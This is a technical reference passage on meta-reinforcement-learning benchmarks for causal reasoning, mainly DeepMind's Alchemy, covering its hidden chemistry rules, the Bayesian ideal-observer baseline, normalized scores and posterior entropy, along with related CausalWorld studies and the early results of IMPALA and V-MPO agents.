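### Separating causal training from extra data

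The best-controlled comparison so far tests prediction rather than control. *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) trained models to predict what happens when a CausalWorld finger pushes a block. Resani and Shi saved the simulator's exact state and ran the simulation from it twice, once with one finger movement and once with its mirror image. The difference between the two outcomes is the effect of choosing the first movement over the second.

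Resani and Shi trained two models on the same pairs of runs. The control model learned from each run separately, while the Do-JEPA model also learned to predict the difference between the two runs in a pair. Any gap between the models therefore comes from the training objective, not from extra data. When block mass and friction changed at test time, the Do-JEPA model's error in predicting the effect of an action on the block was about 20 per cent lower than the control's, but its error in predicting what would happen next was 51 to 53 per cent higher. This increase disappeared when they applied the new objective to a model that had already finished ordinary training, and the error on effects was still 13 per cent lower than with further ordinary training.

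The experiment also showed a risk in building tests on CausalWorld. In Resani and Shi's first version, the way they drew the samples revealed whether the block would respond. A classifier using only this sampling information scored 0.834 at telling the cases apart, where 0.5 is chance. They rebuilt the test so that this score fell to 0.5, then repeated the comparison on three newly generated datasets.

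This is fairly good evidence that training on interventions can improve a model's predictions of what actions do more than ordinary training on the same data. Resani and Shi measured only prediction in CausalWorld, so the result does not show that a robot using the model would fill more of the goal.

### How far CausalWorld is still in use

As of September 2025, the last update to Ahmed and colleagues' public code was in November 2022. Researchers still use the simulator, but often without its original tasks and protocols, as in *Do-JEPA* (2026) and *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026). In the second paper's task, a single movable finger has to touch a target before touching any other object. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) includes CausalWorld in the experimental design for a new kind of world model but reports no results from it. *Do World Models Make Better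 Robots?* (2026), a survey of robot benchmarks, also cites CausalWorld.

Training under one set of conditions and testing under another is common well beyond CausalWorld. RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, has 50 tasks, each with clean and randomized scenes. In *CSWAM*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on 2,500 demonstrations from clean scenes only. An earlier model, FastWAM, succeeded in 76.68 per cent of clean trials but only 10.16 per cent of randomized ones. The paper's own model, CSWAM, reached 84.46 and 45.18 per cent, respectively.

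Liu and colleagues also trained CSWAM on a mixture that included 25,000 demonstrations from randomized scenes. It then succeeded in 94.7 per cent of trials in clean scenes and 94.3 per cent in randomized ones. The mixture contained eleven times as many demonstrations, so the training sets differed in size as well as variety. The result still resembles Ahmed and colleagues' 2020 finding that policies coped with the kinds of change they were trained on.

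FastWAM's policy, like the CausalWorld baselines, acts only on the current observation, whereas CSWAM's receives earlier ones too. CSWAM also uses a different system for processing images, so its overall gain cannot be credited to memory alone.

Another current benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, changes the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting state, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background texture, the sensor noise and the layout of the objects. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) tests policies on 24 of its tasks, and on the original LIBERO benchmark with the range of starting positions enlarged by 3 to 9 centimetres. These tests resemble CausalWorld's changes of colour and pose, but none of the seven changes in LIBERO-Plus affects a hidden property such as an object's mass or the friction of a surface.

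## Alchemy: hidden rules redrawn for every episode

In Alchemy, a player dips stones into coloured potions to make the stones more valuable, then drops them into a cauldron to collect points. Each episode has a new chemistry, a set of hidden rules for what each potion does to each stone and what each stone is worth, so what the player learned about particular potions in the last episode no longer holds. A player that ignores the chemistry will waste many of its potions, whereas a CausalWorld agent may be able to push a block properly without knowing its mass.

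### Ten trials under one chemistry

A trial starts with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron on a table. The stones vary in size, colour and shape, and the brightness of a marker on each stone shows its current value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15. The potions come in six colours. Dipping a stone into a potion uses up the potion, even if the stone doesn't change.

A stone's value counts toward the score only if the player drops the stone into the cauldron before the trial ends, so a stone with a negative value does no harm if the player leaves it out. The maximum score is 3 × 15 = 45 points per trial, or 450 per episode, but the available potions often make that impossible.

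New stones and potions appear at the start of each trial, but the chemistry stays the same for all ten trials in an episode. The player gets 30 stones and 120 potions over the episode. What the player learns by experimenting with a potion in the first trial can help in the other nine.

Wang and colleagues released two versions of the game. In the 3D version, the agent sees the table in first person, as a colour image of 96 by 72 pixels. It also senses its hand's acceleration, the distance to the hand, the force on it and whether it is holding something. It has nine kinds of action for moving around, handling objects and grabbing them. A trial lasts 60 seconds at 30 frames per second, or 1,800 frames. Informal tests suggested that motivated people can become good at the game with enough practice.

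The symbolic version has the same chemistries but doesn't require the agent to see or move. According to *Hands-on Alchemy*, a tutorial on the software in Analytics India Magazine, the agent receives 39 numbers at each step: five for each stone (its three visible features, its value and whether it is already in the cauldron) and two for each potion. The agent chooses one of 40 actions. Action 0 does nothing, and the other 39 each put one of the three stones into one of the twelve potions or the cauldron (3 × 13).

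These actions refer to potions by their position in the list, not by colour. *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions* (AlKhamissi, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2021) points out that the same action might use a pink potion in one trial and an orange one in another. An agent that has learned what pink potions do still has to find them in the list.

A symbolic trial has 20 steps, and the agent needs at most 15 of them because it has only twelve potions to use and three stones to exchange for reward. In a combined version, the agent acts in the 3D game but also receives the symbolic observations.

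The code for both versions is public. DeepMind's *dm_alchemy* repository is now archived, but its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone keep using and changing the code.

### The cube behind the stones

Every stone has a latent state, c, which is a corner of a cube. It consists of three coordinates, each −1 or 1, so c ∈ {−1, 1}³ and there are eight possible states. A stone's value depends only on the sum of its coordinates:

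R(c) = 15 if c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 3, and otherwise R(c) = c₁ + c₂ + c₃.

One corner is therefore worth 15, three are worth 1, three are worth −1 and one is worth −3. Each step towards the best corner adds 2 points, except the last, which adds 14. A single stone at the best corner earns more than three stones worth 1 each, so it is usually worth using potions to get one there.

A potion has an effect, p, which points in one of six directions: up or down along one of the three axes. If G is the set of edges that exist in the current chemistry, the stone's new state is

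c′ = c + 2p if the edge from c to c + 2p is in G, and otherwise c′ = c.

If a potion raises the first coordinate, it moves a stone at (−1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 1). A stone already at (1, 1, 1) stays there, because no corner lies further in that direction.

The player sees only the stones' appearance and the potions' colours. Two maps, drawn at random for each episode, connect these to the hidden coordinates and effects.

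The stone map determines what a stone in each latent state looks like. In the simplest case, each coordinate corresponds to one visible feature. For example, the first might be colour, with −1 for purple and 1 for blue. The map can flip each feature independently, which gives 2³ = 8 versions. It can also leave the cube unrotated or rotate it 45 degrees around one of its three axes, which gives four options, for a total of 4 × 8 = 32 stone maps.

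Turning the cube makes a potion's effect harder to understand. After a turn around the third axis and rescaling, the first two visible features are (c₁ − c₂)/2 and (c₁ + c₂)/2. Each can be −1, 0 or 1, where 0 is a medium size, an in-between colour or a half-rounded shape. Raising c₁ from −1 to 1 raises both features by one level. In an example from *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025), yellow potions change a stone's size and roundness by one level each, while pink potions change only its colour, by two levels.

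According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, none of the 1,000 evaluation episodes supplied with the benchmark uses a turned cube. In those episodes, every potion that works changes exactly one visible feature.

The potion map determines each colour's effect. The colours form three fixed pairs: green and red, yellow and orange, turquoise and pink. There are 3! = 6 ways to assign the pairs to the three axes, and 2³ = 8 ways to choose which colour in each pair raises the coordinate and which lowers it. This gives 6 × 8 = 48 potion maps.

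### Missing edges and the number of chemistries

A cube has twelve edges, but most chemistries lack some of them. A rule called a precondition removes edges by making changes along one axis depend on a stone's position on another. For example, colour might change only in round stones. An edge parallel to axis i exists only if its coordinate on some other axis j has a given value, −1 or 1. There are three choices for i, two for j and two for the value, which gives twelve possible preconditions.

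A chemistry can have up to three preconditions, provided that a stone can still get from any corner to any other. This rules out, for example, a chemistry in which colour changes only in pointy stones and shape changes only in blue ones, because a purple round stone could never become blue or pointy.

Wang and colleagues count 109 permitted graphs. The generator first picks the number of preconditions, from 0 to 3 with equal probability, and then picks a graph at random from those with that number. The breakdown below follows from these rules.

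| Preconditions | Permitted graphs | Edges that remain | Probability of each graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 1/48 |
| 2 | 48 | 8 or 9 | 1/192 |
| 3 | 48 | 7 | 1/192 |

The full number of chemistries is the product of the three choices:

109 graphs × 48 potion maps × 32 stone maps = 167,424.

They are not all equally likely, because the full cube accounts for a quarter of all episodes. Wang and colleagues count about 124 billion possible starting positions when they include the different stones and potions a trial can begin with. That count excludes variations in lighting and in where the objects sit on the table.

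### From −3 to 15, with and without a detour

Suppose the cube is full and the visible features are aligned with the latent coordinates. The first coordinate is colour (purple or blue), the second is size (small or large) and the third is shape (round or pointy). Green turns purple stones blue, yellow makes small stones large, and turquoise makes round stones pointy. Red, orange and pink do the reverse. A player can then turn the worst stone into the best with three potions:

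| Potion | Stone afterwards | Latent state | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Small purple round | (−1, −1, −1) | −3 |
| Green | Small blue round | (1, −1, −1) | −1 |
| Yellow | Large blue round | (1, 1, −1) | 1 |
| Turquoise | Large blue pointy | (1, 1, 1) | 15 |

On a full cube, the three potions work in any order. A precondition that colour changes only in round stones removes two edges. The route in the table still works, because green comes before turquoise. But a player who starts with turquoise and yellow ends up with a large purple pointy stone worth 1. On the full cube, a green potion would then raise its value to 15. With the precondition, the green potion is used up without changing the stone.

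To finish the stone, the player must first use pink to make it round again, which lowers its value to −1. Green then turns it blue, and a second turquoise makes it pointy and worth 15. The player has used six potions, half the trial's supply, instead of three. Wang and colleagues note that missing edges can force a player to make a stone look less like the goal before it can reach the goal.

With three preconditions, the detour can be much longer. Suppose size changes only in purple stones, and shape changes only in small blue stones. A large blue round stone worth 1 differs from the best stone only in shape, but it needs seven potions to become that stone: red, orange, green, turquoise, red, yellow and green. It passes through all six other corners of the cube, including the one worth −3. Even a player who knows the chemistry perfectly may do better to cash this stone in for one point and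 save the potions for other stones.

### What stays the same in every episode

A player who has seen thousands of chemistries can't use the details of any of them in the next episode, but some regularities hold in all of them. Wang and colleagues list five:

1. Within an episode, stones that look the same have the same value and respond to potions in the same way, and potions of the same colour have the same effects.
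2. Only eight stone appearances can occur in an episode. They form the corners of a cube, and potions move stones only along its edges.
3. Each potion colour moves stones in only one direction, along parallel edges. If red turns one blue stone purple, it won't make another stone larger.
4. The colours always come in the same three pairs with opposite effects. If orange makes stones larger, yellow makes them smaller.
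5. Some edges may be missing, but only in the patterns that the preconditions allow.

An agent learns these regularities in the outer loop of meta-RL. It can then use them in the inner loop to work out the current chemistry quickly, because each one lets it draw conclusions about potions and stones it has not tried. Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022) point out in *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* that an optimal agent has to understand and use these constraints to rule out possible causal links quickly.

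### How much one potion can reveal

In the same simple case, the player knows that the cube is full and the features are aligned, but not which of the 48 potion maps applies. The player dips a small purple round stone into a red potion, and the stone turns blue. Red could have had six effects, each occurring in 8 of the 48 maps, so 8 maps remain. The player now also knows that green turns blue stones purple.

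Next, the player tries yellow, and the stone becomes large. Yellow could have acted on size or shape, in either direction, so this result leaves 2 of the 8 maps. The remaining pair, turquoise and pink, must act on shape, so the player needs only a third potion to learn which of the two makes stones pointy and identify the right map out of 48.

Sometimes a potion does nothing because the stone is already at the end of the axis that the potion moves it towards. This also provides information, but less:

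| Potion tried | Maps left if the stone changes | Maps left if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| One colour from the first pair | 48 → 8 | 48 → 24 |
| One colour from the second pair | 8 → 2 | 8 → 4 |
| One colour from the third pair | 2 → 1 | 2 → 1 |

If the first potion has no effect, its opposite will change the same stone, which reduces the possible maps from 24 to 8. The same method works for the second pair, and the third pair always needs only one potion. This method takes three to five potions, four on average, as long as the right colours are on the table.

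By contrast, a learner that knows only the first regularity has to treat the effect of each of the six colours on each of the eight stones as a separate fact, which makes 6 × 8 = 48 facts. (There are also 48 potion maps, but the two numbers are unrelated.) Even if it never repeated a test, it would need 48 potions, the entire supply of four trials. In practice it would need more, because it can test a combination only when the right stone and the right potion turn up together. Once it also knows that each colour always moves stones in the same direction, it has only six facts to learn, one per colour. Knowing the pairs reduces the number to three.

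Missing edges make the problem harder, but the fifth regularity helps with them too. Suppose the green potion turns a large purple round stone blue but does nothing to a large purple pointy one. The stones differ only in shape, so the colour change must depend on shape in this chemistry. The player can conclude that the green potion won't work on a small purple pointy stone either. If edges could go missing in any pattern, the player would have to test that stone separately.

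A single potion can also be enough for a player who knows the regularities to work out what the best stone looks like without having seen one. In Analytics India Magazine's tutorial, the first stone is small, purple and halfway between round and pointy, with a value of −1. The first potion makes it large and lowers its value to −3. The halfway shape shows that the cube has been turned. Because the potion changed only the size, the turn must be around the size axis, which mixes colour and shape. The stone is now at the worst corner, and the best corner is always directly opposite, so the best stone must be small, blue and halfway between round and pointy, and only one of the 32 stone maps is still possible.

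### Why the task had to be both rich and fully specified

Wang and colleagues wanted a family of tasks that was both "interesting" and "accessible", two properties that earlier benchmarks had rarely combined. Interesting tasks have causal relations, parts that combine in different ways, general principles to discover and sequences of actions to plan. Tasks are accessible if researchers know exactly how each one is generated.

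Bandit problems were common in early meta-RL research. In these problems, an agent chooses among levers, each of which gives a reward with its own hidden probability. They are accessible, because researchers can work out how a perfect learner would play, but not very interesting, because there is little structure to discover. In the standard version, pulling one lever reveals nothing about the others and doesn't change what the next pull will do, so the agent never has to combine separate discoveries into a plan.

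Collections of Atari games, by contrast, are varied and demanding, but nobody can write down the distribution the games come from or exactly what they have in common. An agent's failure on a new game is therefore hard to interpret, as with the robot that trained on doors and failed on drawers. Wang and colleagues also cite Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, as a benchmark whose underlying structure is not transparent.

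Alchemy is much simpler than an Atari game in some respects. Wang and colleagues can write out a complete chemistry as 28 zeros and ones: 12 for the edges, 9 for the potion map and 7 for the stone map. A player still has to experiment, combine the results and plan several steps ahead. But researchers can list every chemistry consistent with what the player has seen so far, so they can build an ideal observer, a reference agent that is given the rules for generating chemistries and updates the probability of each one by Bayes' rule. They can then compare other agents' scores with its score.

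## The ideal observer: the score that the available evidence allows

An Alchemy score is hard to judge on its own because the maximum of 450 points per episode is usually out of reach. The ideal observer is meant to set a fairer standard, which is the best average score any player could achieve with the same evidence.

The ideal observer comes from research on perception. *Contributions of Ideal Observer Theory to Vision Research* (Geisler, 2010) defines it as a hypothetical device that performs a perceptual task optimally given the available information. Suppose people try to spot a faint light on a noisy screen and are right 80 per cent of the time. If an ideal observer would also score 80 per cent, the noise accounts for all their errors, but if it would score 95 per cent, people are losing information somewhere between the screen and their answer.

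In that experiment, everyone sees the same screen whatever they do. In Alchemy, the player's actions determine what evidence it gets, so the ideal observer has to plan as well as infer.

### Updating beliefs and planning with them

An agent is Bayes-optimal if it earns the highest possible expected reward, averaged over the hidden rules it might face. It starts with a prior probability b(θ) for each possible set of hidden rules θ. After taking action a and observing o, it updates its belief state by Bayes' rule:

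b′(θ) = P(o | θ, a) b(θ) / Σ P(o | θ′, a) b(θ′), with the sum over all possible θ′.

It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, counting both the reward now and the rewards that the new belief state will make possible. If n steps remain, the value of a belief state is

Vₙ(b) = maxₐ Σₒ P(o | b, a) [r + Vₙ₋₁(b′)], with V₀ = 0.

The agent can calculate this backwards from the last step, a method known as dynamic programming. (In a game like Alchemy, the value also depends on what is on the table.)

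In the lamp room from the start of this reference, there are four equally likely wirings, the agent earns one point for each step with light, and each raised switch costs 0.2 points per step. With ten steps to go, the two sensible first actions compare as follows:

| First action | Expected reward now | Expected reward from the other nine steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise both switches | 0.60 | 6.10 | 6.70 |
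| Raise A alone | 0.30 | 6.55 | 6.85 |

Raising A alone loses the agent 0.30 points immediately, because the lamp lights under only two of the four wirings. But the result helps it choose better later, which gains it 0.45 points. This gain is the value of information. A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't need a separate drive to explore, because its calculation already includes the value of what it might learn.

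An agent can update its beliefs correctly and still not be Bayes-optimal. Thompson sampling, for example, picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. In the lamp room, such an agent has a one-in-four chance of starting with the hypothesis that the lamp needs both switches, in which case it raises both and learns nothing.

An agent that knows the wiring from the start earns 7.5 points on average over the ten steps. The Bayes-optimal agent earns 6.85, so not knowing the wiring at the start lowers its average score by 0.65 points. This loss stays the same in longer episodes, so it becomes a smaller share of the total.

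### Bandits, where the calculation is easy

The computation needed to plan with belief states grows quickly, because every possible result of every action leads to a new belief state from which the agent has to plan again. Bandit problems are an exception. Their levers are independent, so the player can assess each one separately and only has to remember how often it has won and lost.

The Gittins index, which the statistician John Gittins described in 1979, gives each lever a single number based on its own record. When later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones, the best policy is always to pull the lever with the highest index. Suppose one lever has won 50 times in 100 pulls, while another is untried and equally likely to have any winning probability. Both have an expected winning rate of one half, but the untried lever has the higher index because it might turn out to be much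 better, and if it doesn't, the player can go back to the first.

This shortcut doesn't work for potions in Alchemy, because learning about the green potion also gives the player information about the red one, and each potion changes a stone that the player may want to use again.

### Why training should lead to the same behaviour

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why a trained meta-RL agent should behave as if it used Bayes' rule, even though nobody programs the rule into it.

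Prediction is the simplest case. Suppose a network has to predict coin tosses, and every training episode uses a new coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The network is never told this chance, but among all the episodes that begin with two heads, the third toss is heads three-quarters of the time. A network that gives any other probability after two heads will have a higher average logarithmic loss, the usual measure of error. In general, after h heads in n tosses, the best prediction for the chance of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is also what Bayes' rule gives.

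The training data therefore contain the results of Bayesian updating, and the network only has to fit them. The network needs memory because the right prediction depends on earlier tosses. When Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on this task, its memory states formed almost the same pattern as the counts of heads and tails that an exact Bayesian predictor would keep.

Decisions are harder to learn than predictions, because nobody can show the agent the best action during training. The agent has to improve its policy using episodes that the policy itself produces. Ortega and colleagues suggest starting with random actions and gradually favouring those that seem to lead to more reward. If training reaches the best possible policy, the agent will be Bayes-optimal for the tasks it trained on.

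Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-lever bandit problems. They chose tasks whose optimal solutions they could calculate, using Gittins indices for the bandits. For each task, they trained ten recurrent networks on episodes of 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents, and in two examples they still did so when the episodes lasted 30 steps.

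### What "in the limit" leaves out

Wang and colleagues cite both papers when they write that agents of this kind can become Bayes-optimal "in the limit of training". This requires a network that can represent the optimal policy and has enough memory for the evidence that the policy uses. Training must also include enough episodes and find the best solution, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". Even then, the result holds only for the tasks in the training distribution.

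The difficulty also depends on the task. In the coin task, heads followed by tails requires the same prediction as tails followed by heads, so the network can treat many histories alike. Without such regularities, the number of histories the network must distinguish can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

Mikulik and colleagues likewise warn that training may not find the optimal policy in more complex cases. Their success with two-lever bandits is good evidence for the theory, but it doesn't show how much training a task like Alchemy would need. If a trained agent falls short of the ideal observer, at least one of the conditions has failed, but the score alone doesn't show which.

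### Alchemy's three reference agents

Wang and colleagues wrote three reference agents by hand, none of which needs any training. All three use the actions of the symbolic version.

The ideal observer keeps a belief state over all possible chemistries and updates it throughout the episode. To choose an action, it does the following:

1. For every combination of a stone and a potion, it lists the possible results, the probability of each, and the belief state that each would lead to.
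2. For every result, it repeats the whole calculation with the stones and potions that would be left, until the trial has nothing more to offer.
3. It averages the values of the results, weighted by their probabilities.
4. For every stone, it also works out the value of cashing it in now, which is the stone's own value plus whatever the remaining stones can still earn.
5. It takes the action with the highest total, observes what happens and updates its beliefs.

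Suppose the player has one stone worth 1 and one turquoise potion left. The stone is one step from the best corner, and no edges are missing. The player knows that turquoise moves stones along the axis that leads to that corner, but thinks both directions are equally likely. Cashing in the stone now earns 1 point. If the player uses the potion first, the stone either rises to 15 or, if the potion pushes the other way, stays at 1 because it is already at the lower end of the axis. The expected value is (15 + 1)/2 = 8, so the ideal observer uses the potion.

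The oracle runs the same kind of search but is given the chemistry at the start. Each action then has only one possible result, so the oracle has nothing to learn and doesn't need to average over possible results.

The random heuristic doesn't plan at all. It picks a stone at random and applies random potions until the stone is worth 15, then cashes it in and starts on another. When the potions run out, it cashes in any stone with a positive value. (This is how Wang and colleagues describe it in words. Their pseudocode picks a new stone at random before every action, which could lead to a different score.)

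Wang and colleagues report these average scores over 1,000 episodes, with standard errors. The last column is each average divided by ten, the number of trials in an episode.

| Agent | What it knows about the chemistry | Score per episode | Score per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Everything | 288.5 ± 1.5 | 28.9 |
| Ideal observer | How the game generates it, plus what it has observed | 284.4 ± 1.6 | 28.4 |
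| Random heuristic | Nothing | 145.7 ± 1.5 | 14.6 |

Even the oracle averages less per trial than the value of two top stones, which shows how much the supply of potions limits the score. The random heuristic earns about half as much as the ideal observer without learning anything. Every stone displays its current value, so an agent can dip stones at random and still recognize when one has reached 15.

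### The normalized score

An agent that scores 145 points has therefore shown no sign of understanding the chemistry, although its score is about half of the ideal observer's. A normalized score corrects for this:

normalized score = (agent − random heuristic) / (ideal observer − random heuristic).

The denominator is 284.4 − 145.7 = 138.7 points. On this scale, the random heuristic scores 0 and the ideal observer scores 1. An agent with 215 points scores 0.50, and the oracle scores 1.03. An agent that does nothing earns no points and scores −1.05. The better of the two agents that Wang and colleagues trained on the standard 3D game scored 0.08.

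The scale does not measure what share of the rules an agent has learned. An agent that knows that potions come in opposite pairs but can't plan three steps ahead might score close to 0, and an agent that plans well with partial knowledge might score well above 0.5.

### How close the ideal observer comes to the best possible score

Alchemy's ideal observer is not fully optimal because it plans only to the end of the current trial. It carries what it has learned into the next trial, but it gives no weight to an experiment's benefits in later trials. Suppose it has one potion of an unknown type left, and its only remaining stone is worth −3. A single potion can raise the stone to −1 at most, so the observer can't earn any more points in this trial. It therefore assigns no value to testing the potion. A fully optimal agent would test it if the result could help in the next trial.

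Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They explain that planning over the whole episode would take too much computation and would add little, because one trial is usually enough to rule out most chemistries. In one trial, there are 12! × 3¹², or about 250 trillion, ways to use twelve distinct potions on three stones. A program can skip many of these because potions of the same colour are interchangeable, but to plan across ten trials it would also have to account for every set of stones and potions that might appear later.

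The published scores suggest that Wang and colleagues are right that little is lost. This inference assumes that the oracle's search finds the best play in every trial. Each trial brings new stones and potions whatever the player did before, so an oracle that is optimal in every trial is also optimal over the episode. No agent that has to discover the chemistry can beat it on average, so the best such agent must score at least the ideal observer's 284.4 points and at most the oracle's 288.5.

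That range is only 4.1 points wide, or about 3 per cent of the normalized scale. Its width is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 2.2 points if the two reference agents played different episodes, and probably less if they played the same 1,000. Either way, the ideal observer is close enough to optimal to serve as a standard for agents that score far below it.

The narrow gap suggests that the total score hardly rewards efficient experimenting, because starting without any knowledge of the chemistry lowers a perfect reasoner's total by at most about 4 points. An agent that played the first trial no better than the random heuristic, but learned the whole chemistry from it and matched the oracle in the other nine trials, would earn about 14.6 + 9 × 28.85 = 274 points, or 0.93 when normalized. Even if it earned nothing in the first trial, it would score 0.82. A high total therefore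 shows that an agent learned enough about the chemistry and used it, but not that it chose its experiments well.

Results from individual trials are more informative about whether an agent is experimenting on purpose. The ideal observer uses fewer potions in the last trial than in the first. In the first trial, it often tries potions that have no effect, while later it mostly uses potions that make a difference. An agent whose potion use follows the same pattern is more likely to be experimenting on purpose.

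### Posterior entropy: what the agent's actions have revealed

An agent can score low because it never gathered the evidence it needed, or because it had the evidence and didn't use it. To distinguish between these faults, Wang and colleagues calculate what the ideal observer would believe after seeing the agent's actions and their results. They then measure the uncertainty that remains in those beliefs (the posterior entropy).

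Entropy is normally defined as H = −Σ b(θ) log b(θ), which equals log N if N chemistries remain and all are equally likely. Wang and colleagues use log N throughout, although some chemistries are more likely than others. Before the episode begins, this gives log₂ 167,424 = 17.4 bits, slightly more than the exact entropy of 16.3 bits, because the full cube is so common.

The first stones can remove some of the uncertainty before the player uses a potion. Suppose one of them is small, purple and round, with a value of −3. This shows that the cube isn't turned and that the best stone is large, blue and pointy. The stone map is then known, which leaves 109 × 48 = 5,232 possible chemistries, or 12.4 bits of uncertainty.

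If an agent's score is low and posterior entropy is still high at the end of the episode, the agent probably didn't run enough useful experiments. If entropy is low instead, its actions revealed the chemistry, but it failed to use that information. In the lamp room, an agent that fails this second way might try A alone, then B alone, and then leave both switches down for the rest of the episode. Its two experiments reduce the entropy from 2 bits to 0, but over ten steps it earns only 0.6 points on average, compared with 6.85 for the Bayes-optimal agent.

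The measure describes the evidence that the agent's actions produced, not what the agent noticed or remembered. An agent that dips stones at random will rule out many chemistries, so low entropy doesn't show that the agent meant to experiment. Some remaining entropy isn't necessarily a fault either, because learning some answers can't raise the score, as in the lamp room.

### What a matching score would show

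Wang and colleagues write that an agent with the ideal observer's score would demonstrate a thorough understanding of the task's structure. This is a reasonable description of the agent's behaviour, since it is hard to see how it could do so well across thousands of unfamiliar chemistries without using the regularities they share. But the score would not show that the agent keeps a list of possible chemistries and their probabilities, as the ideal observer does.

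Mikulik and colleagues examined this question by trying to translate the internal states of their trained networks into those of the optimal agents, and the reverse. Translating from the network to the optimal agent worked well, and the translated states led to nearly the same outputs. The reverse translation was often less accurate. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks kept distinctions the task didn't require. For example, an optimal predictor of coin flips is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because only the counts matter. A network may be in a different state after each sequence, so the optimal predictor's state isn't enough to determine the network's.

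They also found that in the bandit tasks, even untrained networks often had internal states that matched the optimal agent's fairly well. They attribute this to the tendency of a large random network to give every history its own state, from which a flexible translator can recover almost anything. So a match between internal states is weak evidence unless the translated states also produce the right behaviour.

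### When nobody can calculate the exact answer

Few environments allow an exact ideal observer. To build one, researchers need to know the probability of every set of hidden rules and of every observation under each set, and they need enough computing power to plan with the results. Alchemy has a finite list of chemistries, and its potions have no random effects, so a single result rules out every chemistry that conflicts with it. In CausalWorld, an exact calculation looks infeasible because mass and friction can take any value within a range and the robot chooses nine continuous numbers for every action.

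A possible substitute is a network trained to predict what will happen next. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a variant of Alchemy. The agent's aim is to learn as much as possible about the chemistry, with no stones to finish or points to earn. At each of five steps, it chooses any stone and any potion and sees the result, which doesn't affect the stones it can choose next.

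Elmoznino and colleagues built an exact Bayesian predictor that checks every chemistry against the results so far. The probability it assigns to a result is the share of the remaining chemistries that would produce that result. They call the predictor an oracle, but unlike Wang and colleagues' oracle, it does not have access to the true chemistry. They also trained a transformer on random experiments from many chemistries. The transformer learns in context, meaning it adapts its predictions to the results in its input without changing its weights.

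They then trained agents to choose experiments, using rewards calculated from one predictor or the other. The ideal reward would be information gain, which is how much each result is expected to reduce uncertainty about the hidden rules. The simplest substitute is surprise, which is high when the predictor gave the actual result a low probability. Elmoznino and colleagues introduced another reward, which measures how much better the predictions of all later results are when a result is shown than when it is hidden.

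Each agent's score was how well the predictor forecast ten other results from the same chemistry after seeing the agent's experiments. In the standard variant, surprise and the new reward both worked well. An older reward, based on how much better the predictor would do if it saw the same experiment again, did somewhat worse.

In a noisy variant, one randomly chosen type of stone turned into a random stone whenever the agent used it. Agents trained on surprise now did worse than agents that chose experiments at random, while the new reward still worked well. Elmoznino and colleagues prove why surprise is unreliable:

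expected surprise = information gain + randomness that would remain even if the rules were known.

The second term is zero when potions always have the same effect. In the simple Alchemy case described earlier, a potion that turns a purple stone blue reduces the 48 possible potion maps to 8. This result has a probability of 1/6, so both the surprise and the information gained are log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits. With the noisy stone, every result is one of 108 equally likely stones. Each use produces about 6.8 bits of surprise even after the agent has nothing left to learn from it.

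The exact predictor doesn't work in the noisy variant, because an odd result no longer rules out a chemistry. Elmoznino and colleagues used the transformer instead, both to reward the agents and to score them. This shows that a learned predictor can be useful where an exact one isn't available, but the noisy results have no exact standard to check them against.

Their main theorem shows that in environments with random effects where each result also depends on the current state, no reward calculated from a finite number of the predictor's probabilities can equal the expected information gain in every case. The new reward, for instance, also credits the agent for results that help to predict the next state but give no information about the hidden rules. This error disappears when each experiment is independent of the one before, as in their version of Alchemy. The new reward then approaches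 the true information gain as the sequence of experiments gets longer.

The proofs also assume that the network predicts exactly as Bayes' rule would, which again depends on the conditions behind "in the limit". Elmoznino and colleagues warn that a network trained on random experiments may predict less well when an agent chooses informative ones. Even a perfect predictor would replace only the part of the ideal observer that updates beliefs. To calculate the best score in the full game, researchers would still have to plan how to use each trial's twelve potions.

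## Strong reinforcement-learning agents that did not use the structure

In 2021, Wang and colleagues trained two of DeepMind's strongest general-purpose agents, IMPALA and V-MPO, on Alchemy. Both learned to pick up stones, dip them in potions and drop valuable ones into the cauldron. But after billions of training steps, they scored about as well as the random heuristic, which uses no knowledge of the chemistry. Most of the experiments in the paper were designed to find out why.

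### Two agents with good records

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) trains one agent on many tasks at once. Programs called actors play many copies of a game in parallel and send their experience to a central learner. The learner may have updated the policy several times before the experience arrives, so it corrects for the difference between the actor's policy and the current one. If the current policy would choose an action with probability 0.2, and the actor chose it with probability 0.4, the learner gives that step half its normal weight. A cap keeps any single step from counting too much. The agent's memory is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which compresses everything the agent has seen into a fixed-length list of numbers.

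V-MPO, which Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *V-MPO*, introduced, differs mainly in how it improves the policy. A fixed copy of the policy plays for a while, and the agent learns to estimate how much reward usually follows from each state. An action's advantage, A, is the difference between the reward that actually followed and this estimate. V-MPO then discards the half of the actions with the lowest advantages and trains the policy to make the others more likely, each with the weight

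ψ = exp(A/η) / Σ exp(A/η), with the sum over the actions it kept.

The temperature η, which V-MPO adjusts during training, sets how much more weight the best actions get. With η = 1, an action with an advantage of 2 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with an advantage of 0. A further constraint limits how far the policy can move in one update.

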